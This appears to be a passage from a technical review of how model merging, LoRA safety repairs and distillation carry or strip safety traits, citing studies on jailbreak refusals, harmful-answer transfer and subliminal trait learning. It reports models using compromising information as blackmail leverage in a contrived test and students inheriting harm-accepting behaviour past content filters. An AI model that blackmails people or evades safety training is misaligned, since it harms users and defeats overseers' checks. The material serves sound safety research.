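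Inspecting the merged model's attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) would not have revealed the collapse. The researchers searched for the heads that each model needed for its task. Every merge kept 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading copy needed, but graded fewer than 13% of prompts correctly. DARE with TIES kept just 5 of the 17 heads that only the refusal copy needed, yet it produced the most refusals.

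### Merging with a model from before safety training

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that a small change in weights can remove most of a safety gain. They merged pretrained models with their official instruction-tuned versions, mainly using SLERP. Neither the sources nor the merged models used LoRA. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. A weight of 0 is the pretrained model and a weight of 1 is the instruction-tuned one.

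| Weight on the tuned model | ToxiGen safety score | Instruction following (IFEval) | Calibration error | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 19.4% | 0.024 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 35.5% | 0.173 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5% | 0.265 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5% | 0.352 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2% | 0.430 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 77.1% | 0.533 | 56.4 |

ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and here a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is safer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

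The same merge preserved some of these behaviours much better than others. At a weight of 0.9, the merged Gemma kept 98% of the gain in instruction following and 80% of the rise in calibration error, but only 35% of the gain on ToxiGen. At a weight of 0.5, it kept about half of the instruction-following gain and half of the rise in calibration error, but none of the ToxiGen gain. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the loss on ToxiGen.

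Qwen 2.5 7B lost the ToxiGen gain even faster. The pretrained model scored 60.3 and the tuned one 82.8, but every merge scored between 57.8 and 59.3. These figures contradict the paper's claim that no merged model was less safe than the pretrained one, though differences of one or two points may be noise. Some merges also scored slightly higher on WMDP than either parent.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that such merges add no new risk because the pretrained models are already public. But a merge could combine weak safety behaviour with better obedience. At a weight of 0.7, the merged Gemma followed instructions almost three times as often as the pretrained model, so it might also be more useful to someone with a harmful request. ToxiGen and WMDP don't measure whether a model refuses such requests, so this possibility remains untested.

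Half of an update preserved most of the refusals in Choudhary and colleagues' merge but none of the ToxiGen gain in Hu and his co-authors' merge. The merged models were different. Choudhary and colleagues merged two copies of an instruction-tuned model, so both had already been through Google's safety training. Hu and his co-authors used a half weight that removed half of everything a model had learned after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation. Hammoud and colleagues included a misaligned model in their merge.

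The tests also measured different behaviours, one jailbreak refusals and the other ToxiGen performance. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 at every weight up to 0.5, which looks like the lowest score this test can give a model of this kind, so smaller losses or gains below that level would not show up. The results therefore don't support one general rate at which safety survives merging.

### Safe LoRA: projecting the adapter

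Developers can also use weight arithmetic to restore refusals that an adapter has weakened. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the adapter after training, using no extra data. Their main experiments used rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer. The method treats each adapted matrix separately:

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For Llama 2, these can be the public pretrained and chat models.
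2. Calculate C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C, and compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

The idea is that an update with little in common with V is more likely to damage safety, because V contains the directions in which safety training changed the model. But V contains everything that changed between the two models, including conversational style and instruction following as well as refusals.

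The matrix C is a faster substitute for the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. When V is square, as it is for the adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B, the exact formula is defined only if V is invertible, and it then equals the identity, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues report that the exact version also restored safety, so their calculation presumably differed from the formula, perhaps through rounding or an approximate inverse.

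Multiplying by C can also shrink the update. If V has singular values σᵢ, C scales the part of ΔW along the matching output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖. With σᵢ = 0.3 and ‖V‖ = 3, only 3% of that part remains. Some of the safety gain could therefore come from nearly switching off the adapter in the chosen matrices.

An experiment by Hsu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained adapters on 100 harmful examples and then applied C to every adapted matrix. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adapter had raised the attack success rate from 3.03% to 95.76%, and Safe LoRA returned it to 3.03%. The repaired model scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, and the original model scored 6.31, so deleting the adapter would have produced almost the same scores.

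A better test needs an adapter with a useful skill, so the researchers trained one on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples. They scored summaries by their overlap with human-written ones and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Version | Llama 2: summary score | Llama 2: attack success | Llama 3: summary score | Llama 3: attack success |
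|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 34.0% | 3.0% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Adapter trained on summaries only | 49.6% | 9.7% | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| Adapter trained on the mixture | 50.7% | 45.5% | 49.4% | 20.6% |
| Mixture adapter after Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 10.3% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Safe LoRA kept 95% of the gain in summary quality but only 14% of the rise in successful attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it kept 98% and 28%, respectively. It changed about 11% of the adapted matrices in Llama 2 (7 of 64) and about 35% in Llama 3. The summarising skill and the loss of refusals were therefore at least partly separable in these adapters. Changing more matrices generally harmed the skill more.

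Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack can exaggerate harm. After LoRA training on Alpaca, a large set of ordinary instructions, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 86.67% of the time by this measure. But GPT-4 gave the replies a mean harmfulness score of only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that many of the replies without a refusal probably did little harm. Safe LoRA reduced the two figures to 6.67% and 1.09.

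The method also worked on a version of Llama 2 that was fully fine-tuned on the harmful examples. Attacks on this model succeeded 95.45% of the time. Applying C to the whole update reduced the rate to 3.03%, again the same as the original model's.

### SafeMERGE: replacing part of the adapter

SafeMERGE uses the same V and C to find suspicious layers, but merges them with a second LoRA adapter trained on safe replies to harmful prompts. If ΔW_f is the task adapter's update and ΔW_s the safe adapter's, the rule is

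ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f)

If ρ < τ, use αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Otherwise, use ΔW_f.

For example, with α = 0.7, each selected layer keeps 70% of the task update and gains 30% of the safe one. The best values of the threshold τ were usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising τ selects more layers, which makes the model safer but usually somewhat less skilled.

The similarity ρ tests whether an update lies outside the directions that safety training used, but not whether the update strengthens or undoes that training. Reversing the sign of every number in ΔW_f also reverses the sign of CΔW_f, so ρ stays the same. An update equal to V, which repeats the original safety training, therefore gets the same score as −V, which removes it. Djuhera and colleagues describe low scores as a sign that an update is perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but a low score can show only that it is perpendicular.

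Their comparison also includes RESTA-Instruct, which merges the tuned model with an instruct model. When that is the model from before tuning, W₀, this has a simple effect on a LoRA adapter:

(1 − c)W₀ + c(W₀ + sBA) = W₀ + c(sBA)

Merging the models from before and after tuning is the same as reducing the adapter's strength. It weakens the whole update, whereas SafeMERGE is meant to change only the layers that affect safety.

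The table compares these methods on adapters trained for grade-school maths. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm. All source and repaired models used LoRA.

| Model | Original | Maths adapter | Safe LoRA | Merged with instruct model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 25.9%, 9.5% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
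| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.9%, 15.1% | 77.1%, 13.5% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 69.3%, 17.4% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 78.1%, 19.4% | 65.7%, 17.7% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

Merging with the instruct model worked fairly well on Llama 3.1, keeping 74% of the maths gain and 13% of the rise in unsafe answers. On Qwen 2.5, it kept about half of the maths gain and 44% of the rise in unsafe answers. Any given adapter strength may fail to keep a skill or to remove a side effect.

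SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than they were before any maths training, so it did more than restore lost behaviour. Some of its advantage over Safe LoRA must therefore come from the safe adapter's extra training data. That data might also make the models refuse harmless requests, which the main comparison doesn't measure.

How the method selects layers matters too. When the researchers selected layers by Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to the size of an update, Llama 3.1's maths accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below the original model's, and unsafe answers fell only to 17.4%. The merging formula mattered less. DARE did about as well as a weighted average, while TIES worked on Llama 2's maths adapter but failed in the other settings tested.

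*AlignMerge* (2025) uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's outputs depend on each weight, to limit how far a merged model may move from a safety-trained one. Its examples include ordinary merges whose replies were not toxic enough to count as failures but had drifted from the safety-trained model. Models merged with *AlignMerge* stayed closer to that model without copying its blanket refusals on subjects such as protest.

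### Personality and style

If personality traits added up, merging two adapters would produce the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one raises extraversion by 20 points and agreeableness by 5, and another lowers agreeableness by 15, together they should raise extraversion by 20 and lower agreeableness by 10. An adapter's side effects would therefore matter as much as its intended trait.

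Personalized Soups, a 2023 method, relies on traits combining in this way. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it merges the weights of trained models to suit an individual user's preferences. Merging existing models takes much less compute than training a new one for every mixture of preferences, but the merged model is useful only if it still shows each preference.

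A shared side effect can mask the intended traits. The 134 personality adapters described earlier all shared a direction that produced first-person speech and made up 15% of each adapter's squared norm. Suppose someone adds n such adapters at full strength, and the rest of each update is perpendicular to the others. The shared part's squared norm grows with n², while that of the remaining parts grows with n. The shared direction's portion of the combined update is then

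0.15n² / (0.15n² + 0.85n)

The shared direction makes up 26% of the merged update for two adapters, 51% for six and 64% for ten. The merged model could therefore end up with a strong first-person voice and only faint differences in personality. Averaging the adapters instead of adding them doesn't change these percentages, because it scales everything equally. Subtracting the shared direction before merging might help, but this is a prediction from the algebra, not a measured result.

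Behaviours can also mask each other when they can't appear in the same reply. A reply can be both terse and friendly, but it can't both refuse a request and consist only of a harm grade. Choudhary and colleagues' merged models had to do one or the other, and usually refused. A similar conflict could arise if one adapter makes a model end with a question and another makes it stop after a single sentence.

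Overconfidence and variety of answers are closer to style than refusals are, and Hu et al. found that they change more gradually. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, instruction tuning raised Gemma's average confidence from about 40% to more than 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. In the earlier table, calibration error rose steadily with the tuned model's weight. The half-weight merge kept 47% of the increase on Gemma 3 12B, but only 22% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Some Gemma merges also gave answers that were more varied than the tuned model's and more useful than the pretrained model's.

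Subtracting a trait can harm a model's other abilities more than averaging it away does. According to the survey, aggressively subtracting an update to remove bias often makes text less fluent and lowers task performance, while a cautious subtraction may leave too much of the bias. RESTA, one of the methods Djuhera and colleagues compared, subtracts an unsafe model's parameters from the tuned model. On Qwen 2.5, this reduced unsafe answers from 22.1% to 18.3%, but maths accuracy fell from 77.0% to 56.3%, almost back to the original 54.6%.

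Amplifying an update too much can damage a model's skills. When Hu and his co-authors multiplied the whole instruction-tuning update by 1.1, the model scored 75.4% on IFEval. With a multiplier of 2, its score fell to 10.3% and its accuracy on the hardest maths problems fell to 0.6%. The personality adapters tolerated moderate multipliers, perhaps because their updates were much smaller. Anyone who amplifies a faint trait in a merged model should therefore retest the model's skills.

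### Shortcuts

Averaging can remove shortcuts that models don't share. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava tested this in *Fuse to Forget* (2023) with BERT, a small language model often used for classification. They fine-tuned all its weights, without adapters, to label short film reviews as positive or negative.

To teach a shortcut, the researchers inserted special tokens into about a sixth of the training reviews and let a rule about those tokens decide the label, whatever the review said. Under one rule, the label depended on which of two tokens appeared; under another, on which came first; and under a third, on which one appeared together with an extra context token. The other reviews kept their original labels, but a quarter of them received a random special token, so that the presence of a token did not by itself identify the reviews labelled by the rule.

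The researchers trained each model until it applied its rule correctly more than 95% of the time, then measured accuracy separately on altered and ordinary reviews. A model that ignored the tokens should be right on about half of the altered reviews, because their text no longer predicted the label.

Averaging two models with different shortcuts produced a model that still classified ordinary reviews well but lost both shortcuts. Averaging six models, each with its own shortcut, reduced all six shortcuts close to chance and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. By contrast, a single model trained on all six datasets together lost only a few of the shortcuts.

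Zaman and colleagues explain that merging preserves knowledge the models share, such as how to judge sentiment, which all of them had learned, while unshared knowledge fades. Their analysis of the weights supports this, since the models tended to use similar weights for shared knowledge and different weights for their separate shortcuts.

The same explanation predicts that averaging won't remove a shared flaw. To test this, the researchers trained two models to use the context-token shortcut and gave each another shortcut that the other lacked. After merging, the shared shortcut survived with only a small drop in accuracy, while the separate ones faded. The prediction therefore held for two fully fine-tuned models, but the experiment didn't test a larger merge in which every model had the same flaw.

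In another pair of models, one had learned the context-token rule and the other had learned the simpler rule that depends only on which token appears. Both rules give the right answer whenever the context token is present, so both models scored perfectly on those reviews. But accuracy dropped when the researchers averaged the two models. A merge may not preserve a behaviour that both models share if they produce it by different computations.

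Adapters trained separately on similar data may share a flaw. The flaw is more likely to survive merging if the adapters implement it in the same way, for example through a shared shift towards compliance. Testing each adapter's behaviour can show that they share the flaw, but not whether they implement it in the same way, so the merged model needs its own test even if every adapter has already passed or failed the same one.

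Averaging also reduced social biases in a more realistic experiment. Zaman and colleagues trained one classifier on data where 80% of the positive tweets came from authors of one gender, and another on data where 80% came from one age group, either young or old. Merging such models reduced bias by up to 68% without lowering task performance. However, this was a favourable case for merging because the biases were in different models.

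Accidental shortcuts may fade more easily than deliberately planted ones, since planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger has survived merging with a clean adapter.

### Trait levels before and after merging

The table gives each trait's level before training, in the source model, and after the merge or repair. Retained fractions for the shortcuts are approximate. For unsafe answers and successful attacks, a low retained fraction means the repair worked.

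| Trait and treatment | Training | Starting level | Source level | Merged level | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing jailbreaks, averaged with grading model (Choudhary and colleagues) | Full | 28.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 0.88 |
| Refusing jailbreaks, smaller training set, DARE and TIES (same study) | Full | 28.7% | 77.0% | 29.2% | 0.01 |
| Refusing harmless prompts, averaged with grading model (same study) | Full | 7.1% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 0.62 |
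| Replying with a correct harm grade, averaged with refusal model (same study) | Full | 0.3% | 77.0% | 12.7% | 0.16 |
| ToxiGen safety score, Gemma 3 12B at half weight (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier) | Full | 43.2 | 86.4 | 43.3 | 0.00 |
| ToxiGen safety score, Qwen 2.5 7B at half weight (same study) | Full | 60.3 | 82.8 | 58.5 | −0.08 |
| Calibration error, Gemma 3 12B at half weight (same study) | Full | 0.024 | 0.533 | 0.265 | 0.47 |
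| Successful attacks, Llama 2 after Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues) | LoRA | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 0.14 |
| Unsafe answers, Llama 3.1 merged with instruct model (Djuhera and colleagues) | LoRA | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 0.13 |
| Unsafe answers, Llama 3.1 after SafeMERGE (same study) | LoRA | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | −0.15 |
| Unshared shortcuts, six models averaged (Zaman and colleagues) | Full | About 50% | Above 95% | Near 50% | About 0 |
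| Shared shortcut, two models averaged (same study) | Full | About 50% | Above 95% | Slightly below source | Close to 1 |

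## Traits students learn from a teacher's ordinary answers

Unlike merging, distillation can pass an adapter's traits to a model with a different size, design and base. A student trained on terse replies will become terse, as expected, but it is harder to predict what happens to a trait that appears only faintly in the training text or matters only in situations the text never covers.

Most of the detailed experiments below trained LoRA students, but only two also used adapters to give the teacher its trait. The other teachers were steered models or ordinary released models.

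### How a faint trait can become a strong one

In text distillation, the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the teacher's replies. If the teacher apologises in 30% of its replies to complaints, the best-fitting student does the same. Imitation therefore tends to copy a visible trait at the teacher's rate on prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts, the result depends on how the student generalises.

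A small change in a student model's behaviour on ordinary prompts can come with a large change on other prompts. In an invented example, a student sounds mildly frustrated in 1% of ordinary replies and strongly frustrated in 20% of conversations where the user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Training on a slightly gloomy teacher's answers raises the mild rate to 5%, an increase of 1.65 in log-odds. If the same shift applies to the difficult conversations, strong frustration rises from 20% to 57%. Real traits may not follow this rule, but the example shows how training text with almost no visible gloom could produce a gloomy student.

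### Text, probabilities and graded attempts

Besides learning from a teacher's text or probabilities, a student can learn by on-policy distillation, in which it writes the replies itself and the teacher only grades them. For each token yₜ in a reply, the teacher calculates the probability p it would have given that token. With q as the student's own probability, training minimises the average over the student's replies of

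Σₜ [log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)]

Suppose the student gave "Certainly" a probability of 20% and sampled it. If the teacher gives the word 60%, the term is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the term is log(0.2/0.05) = 1.4, and training makes it less likely. The student never trains on text the teacher wrote, and the teacher can score only what the student already tends to write, so this method might seem to protect the student from the teacher's traits.

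Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that filtering out a teacher's harmful answers offers little protection. They used LoRA adapters to train teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered harmless prompts, and a language model removed any harmful answers. The researchers trained LoRA students on the remaining text, starting from the same instruction-tuned model as the teachers.

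The table shows the share of harmful but coherent answers from students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%. MATH is a set of competition maths problems.

| What the student learned from | Varied prompts | Retained fraction | MATH prompts | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 0.66 | 25.6% | 0.25 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 0.85 | 31.8% | 0.33 |
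| Teacher's grades on the student's own replies | 67.2% | 0.79 | 24.5% | 0.23 |

Students picked up much less of the trait from maths problems than from varied prompts, even though each pass through the data included 7,500 maths problems and only 1,200 varied prompts. A maths solution leaves less room for the teacher's faults, such as bad advice or a careless attitude. The choice of prompts mattered more here than the choice of training method.

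In Askin and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, the teacher's grades on harmless text were enough to make the student misaligned. To test whether the method worked by reinforcing harmful replies that the student occasionally wrote, they removed such replies before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the total. After three passes through the data, these students were about as misaligned as students trained without the filter.

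Using the teacher's probabilities also makes it possible to separate the teacher's effect from the effect of the text. The student still reached 21.8% when the teacher supplied its probabilities for the MATH reference solutions, which it had not written. With the teacher's own solutions, the student reached 28.0% in this comparison, though the paper reports 31.8% elsewhere for what seems to be the same experiment.

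Another test used two faulty versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained to give bad medical tutoring and the other to write bad summaries about sport. Students of the tutoring model gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time when trained on its own text and 51.7% when trained on the summarising model's text. The corresponding rates for students of the summarising model were 16.4% and 12.8%. The teacher's predictions on the text therefore mattered far more than which model had written it. Text distillation can't separate these two effects, because the teacher influences the student only through the text it writes.

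*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measured how quickly on-policy distillation passes on a trait, using teachers with a favourite animal and students built from the same base model. After 5,024 graded replies, every student gave the animal a higher probability than a matched control did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31 across several animals. The median increases peaked at 0.16 to 0.43 by 20,000 to 60,000 replies. Students and controls both became worse at predicting ordinary text, so the trait didn't cause that damage.

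A score for a whole reply contains less information than a grade for each token, but it may be enough to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that students picked up a judge's preference for a particular animal from the scores it gave their lists of numbers or invented words.

The student shared a base model with its teacher or judge in all these experiments, except in some runs with other judges in the last one. The traits could therefore have passed to the student through subliminal learning, which seems to depend on a shared base model.

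### Swapping and dropping answers

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied traits that a model had acquired in ordinary post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash had three traits that the open model Olmo 3 lacked:

- **Negative emotion:** it sounded upset when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
- **Date confusion:** it doubted that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
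- **Blackmail:** in a contrived test, it used compromising information as leverage.

To find out which part of the training caused each trait, a Google team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, from two other companies' models, or from Olmo's original data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The team does not mention LoRA for either the teachers or the students.

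Students showed date confusion and blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers they trained on, but not when the answers came from Olmo's data. Students of the other models also roughly followed their teachers. Students were less confused about the date than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. They picked out subsets they suspected, such as the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved roleplay and the 734 where either answer mentioned a date. For each subset, they trained a new student on each of four versions of the data. The results had the same pattern for roleplay prompts and blackmail as for date prompts and date confusion.

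| Answers to the chosen subset | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| None, prompts dropped | Olmo data | Largely absent |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Largely absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Present |

Replacing Gemini's answers to 5% or 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Someone who looked for the cause only by deleting examples would have wrongly concluded that these ones weren't responsible.

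In random mixtures of the two sets of answers, date confusion increased smoothly with the share from Gemini. Blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini answers and varied more from run to run. Almost every subset the team tried also affected blackmail. One subset consisted of 89 safety-related prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest increased blackmail.

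The comparison with Olmo is weaker for blackmail than for date confusion, because Olmo rarely recognised that it could blackmail anyone. Its low blackmail rate may therefore reflect limited ability instead of better behaviour. This is less of a problem because the other teachers' students also followed their teachers.

Negative emotion was the exception: it decreased when Google switched to Olmo's prompts, but hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Gemini's own prompts may have included frustrating conversations that taught the trait, or Olmo's prompts may have contained too little guidance on how to behave in such conversations. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. Olmo trained on the same data also showed less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash, so pretraining probably contributed too.

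### The same test with open models

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated parts of this work with open models. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning mixture. A student from a different model family then trained on the answers with LoRA for one pass. The teachers were ordinary released models, so their traits did not come from adapters.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of a test where a model handling a company's email discovers an affair. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model with 120 billion weights. Its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% (7 of 150 test runs) to 25.8% (116 of 450) after training, ranging from 21% to 31% across three training runs. The increase appeared almost entirely when the test gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

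Roleplay was involved in 844 of the training prompts, or about 4%. The researcher deleted these prompts in one experiment and had the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B answer them in another.

| Student's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 4.7% |
| All answers from Gemma | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

Rewriting the roleplay answers removed about four-fifths of the increase, but deleting the prompts removed none of it. The rate was still above both the original Nemotron's and Qwen's own 2.0%, so some of the effect may have come from Gemma's other answers.

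The same teacher failed to pass on blackmail to two smaller students. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in 0% to 1% of 90 runs in each condition. It engaged with the test, so an inability to follow the scenario doesn't fully explain its low rate. Llama 3.2 3B blackmailed in at most 1 of 30 runs, but nearly half of its longer outputs degenerated into gibberish, so its low rate reflects its inability to complete the test more than whether it inherited the trait.

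The teacher for false claims about China was the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B. A language model counted how many documented facts each model actively denied in its answers to 90 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Qwen denied about 44%, and the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1%. Llama denied about 35% after training on Qwen's answers, even though every example that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China had been removed.

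The classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples, so there was almost nothing to delete. A student trained on the unfiltered data denied more than 30% of the facts. The researcher then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them, with answers, to that data. The denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen wrote the answers and fell to about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B wrote them.

The filtered student's retained fraction was about 0.79, if Llama's starting level of 1% is also taken as Qwen's reference level. Using 5% for both would give 0.77, so the choice of reference makes little difference. The same calculation gives 0.22 for blackmail in Nemotron, using Nemotron's starting rate for both models.

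The pretrained Qwen3.5-9B was unsuitable as a student in this experiment because it already repeated many of the false claims. A student from the teacher's model family can already have the trait before training, which makes it look as if the student learned it from the teacher.

To test for negative emotion, a student model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, was trained on answers from Gemma 3 27B. A language model rated the most negative statement in each of the student's replies from 0 to 10. The student's average was higher than that of a control student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, but most of its negative replies scored only 1 to 4, so they were less intense than its teacher's.

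The researcher first removed the 1,011 training examples that a judge rated 1 or higher, which left the student with a mean score of 0.68. Combining several judging passes removed 1,988 examples but lowered the mean only to 0.63, and scores from different training runs overlapped. Most of the extra examples were borderline, with 93% never scoring above 2 on any pass.

These results are not a full replication of Google's negative-emotion experiment. Google varied the teacher for a Gemini student and found little effect, while the open-model test compared two teachers for a Qwen student and found a difference. How strongly the teacher showed the trait and how the student behaved before training could both explain the different results. The researcher left out date confusion because none of the eight candidate teachers showed it in 704 replies. Newer Gemini models that should have shown it didn't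 either, so the test may not have been sensitive enough.

### A controlled test with adapter-trained teachers

Released models differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference a student has learned. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made opposite versions of the same teacher by training Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios about choices between a goal and someone's safety. One version learned to accept harm to the person, and the other to avoid it. The paper describes the teachers and students as adapters.

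The teachers then answered science, engineering and maths questions unrelated to these choices. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained students on one correct answer per question from each teacher. They tested the students on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding a risk of human harm. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option.

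| Teacher version | Qwen3-32B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

For Qwen2.5, the gap between students of the two opposite teachers was 88% as large as the gap between the teachers, and for IBM's Granite it was 75% as large. These percentages compare two trained students, so they are not retained fractions, which compare one student before and after training. Comparing two trained students cancels any effect that both sets of answers share.

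Transfer depended on the pair of models. A teacher pair based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B had weaker effects, and its Granite students hardly differed from one another. The students' willingness to answer harmful requests also showed no consistent pattern, but the teachers did not differ significantly on this measure, so the students had little difference to learn.

On-policy distillation, in which Qwen3-32B teachers graded the students' own replies, passed on a smaller difference of 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. Askin and colleagues had found the method about as strong as training on probabilities, but their teachers and students shared a base model and a vocabulary. Tang and Yen had to compare tokens across different vocabularies and used fewer questions, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

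Further training did not fully remove the inherited difference. Preference training on safety data made students of both the original and the harm-accepting teacher avoid harm more often. But the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm only 39.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the student of the original teacher. The Granite students were closer, at 65.5% and 72.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered harm avoidance to below 8% for all four students.

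### Why deletion can fail

In the swapping experiments, Gemini 3 Flash did not show blackmail or date confusion after training on Olmo's answers, so pretraining had not already fixed these traits before the student saw any answers. The prompts were the same in both cases, so they cannot be the sole cause. Neither conclusion applies to negative emotion, which depended on the prompts.

Subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause of trait transfer between models built on different base models. Anthropic reports that it fails in this case, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen through number sequences. This applies to Google's teacher and student, which had different starting weights, and to the open-model pairs, which came from different companies.

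But Tang and Yen found that some of the signal can still be hidden. They looked for tokens in each answer that its own teacher predicted but the opposite teacher did not. Only about 2% of positions met this test, and many of the tokens were ordinary words such as "how" and "held". Excluding these positions from training reduced the gap between Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions left gaps of 27.1 and 26.1. A filter for harmful subject matter would miss these tokens, although much of the trait also passed through the rest of the text.

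A student might also pick up a trait by inferring from Gemma's answers that it is Gemma, then behaving as it has read that Gemma behaves. To test this, the independent researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying as Gemma but sounded just as negative. The three traits in Google's results responded differently to the same changes, which is also evidence against a single "Gemini" identity causing them all.

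The student could still infer a more general character from the answers, such as an assistant that enjoys dramatic roleplay, without attaching a name to it. Mild examples that no filter catches could have the same effect. The experiments do not separate these explanations well. Both fit the smooth increase in date confusion with more Gemini answers and the failure of stricter filtering to reduce negative emotion. For China, the independent researcher notes that broader political content may be responsible, which would also count as mild examples.

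Whichever explanation is right, deleting examples affects training differently from replacing them. Deleting the roleplay prompts leaves the loss with no penalty for bad behaviour in roleplay, so the student handles such prompts with whatever it learned from similar ones. Replacing them adds examples of the desired behaviour, so an update that makes the student behave badly in roleplay increases the loss. This difference matters particularly for LoRA students, since a low-rank update tends to affect many kinds of prompt at once unless the training data discourages it.

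How the teacher's answers are replaced also matters. In the open-model experiment, Qwen wrote new answers without imitating Gemma's. Tang and Yen instead had other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, and this did not remove the trait. For every combination of paraphrasing model and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. When Granite paraphrased the answers, the gap between Qwen2.5 students was 26.5 points, almost the same as without paraphrasing.

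The model that paraphrased the answers also influenced the student. Granite's paraphrases of the original teacher's answers raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance by 18.6 points above its untrained level, while Ministral's lowered it by 14.5. A developer who rewrites data to remove one model's traits may therefore introduce another's.

### Refusals learned from harmless answers

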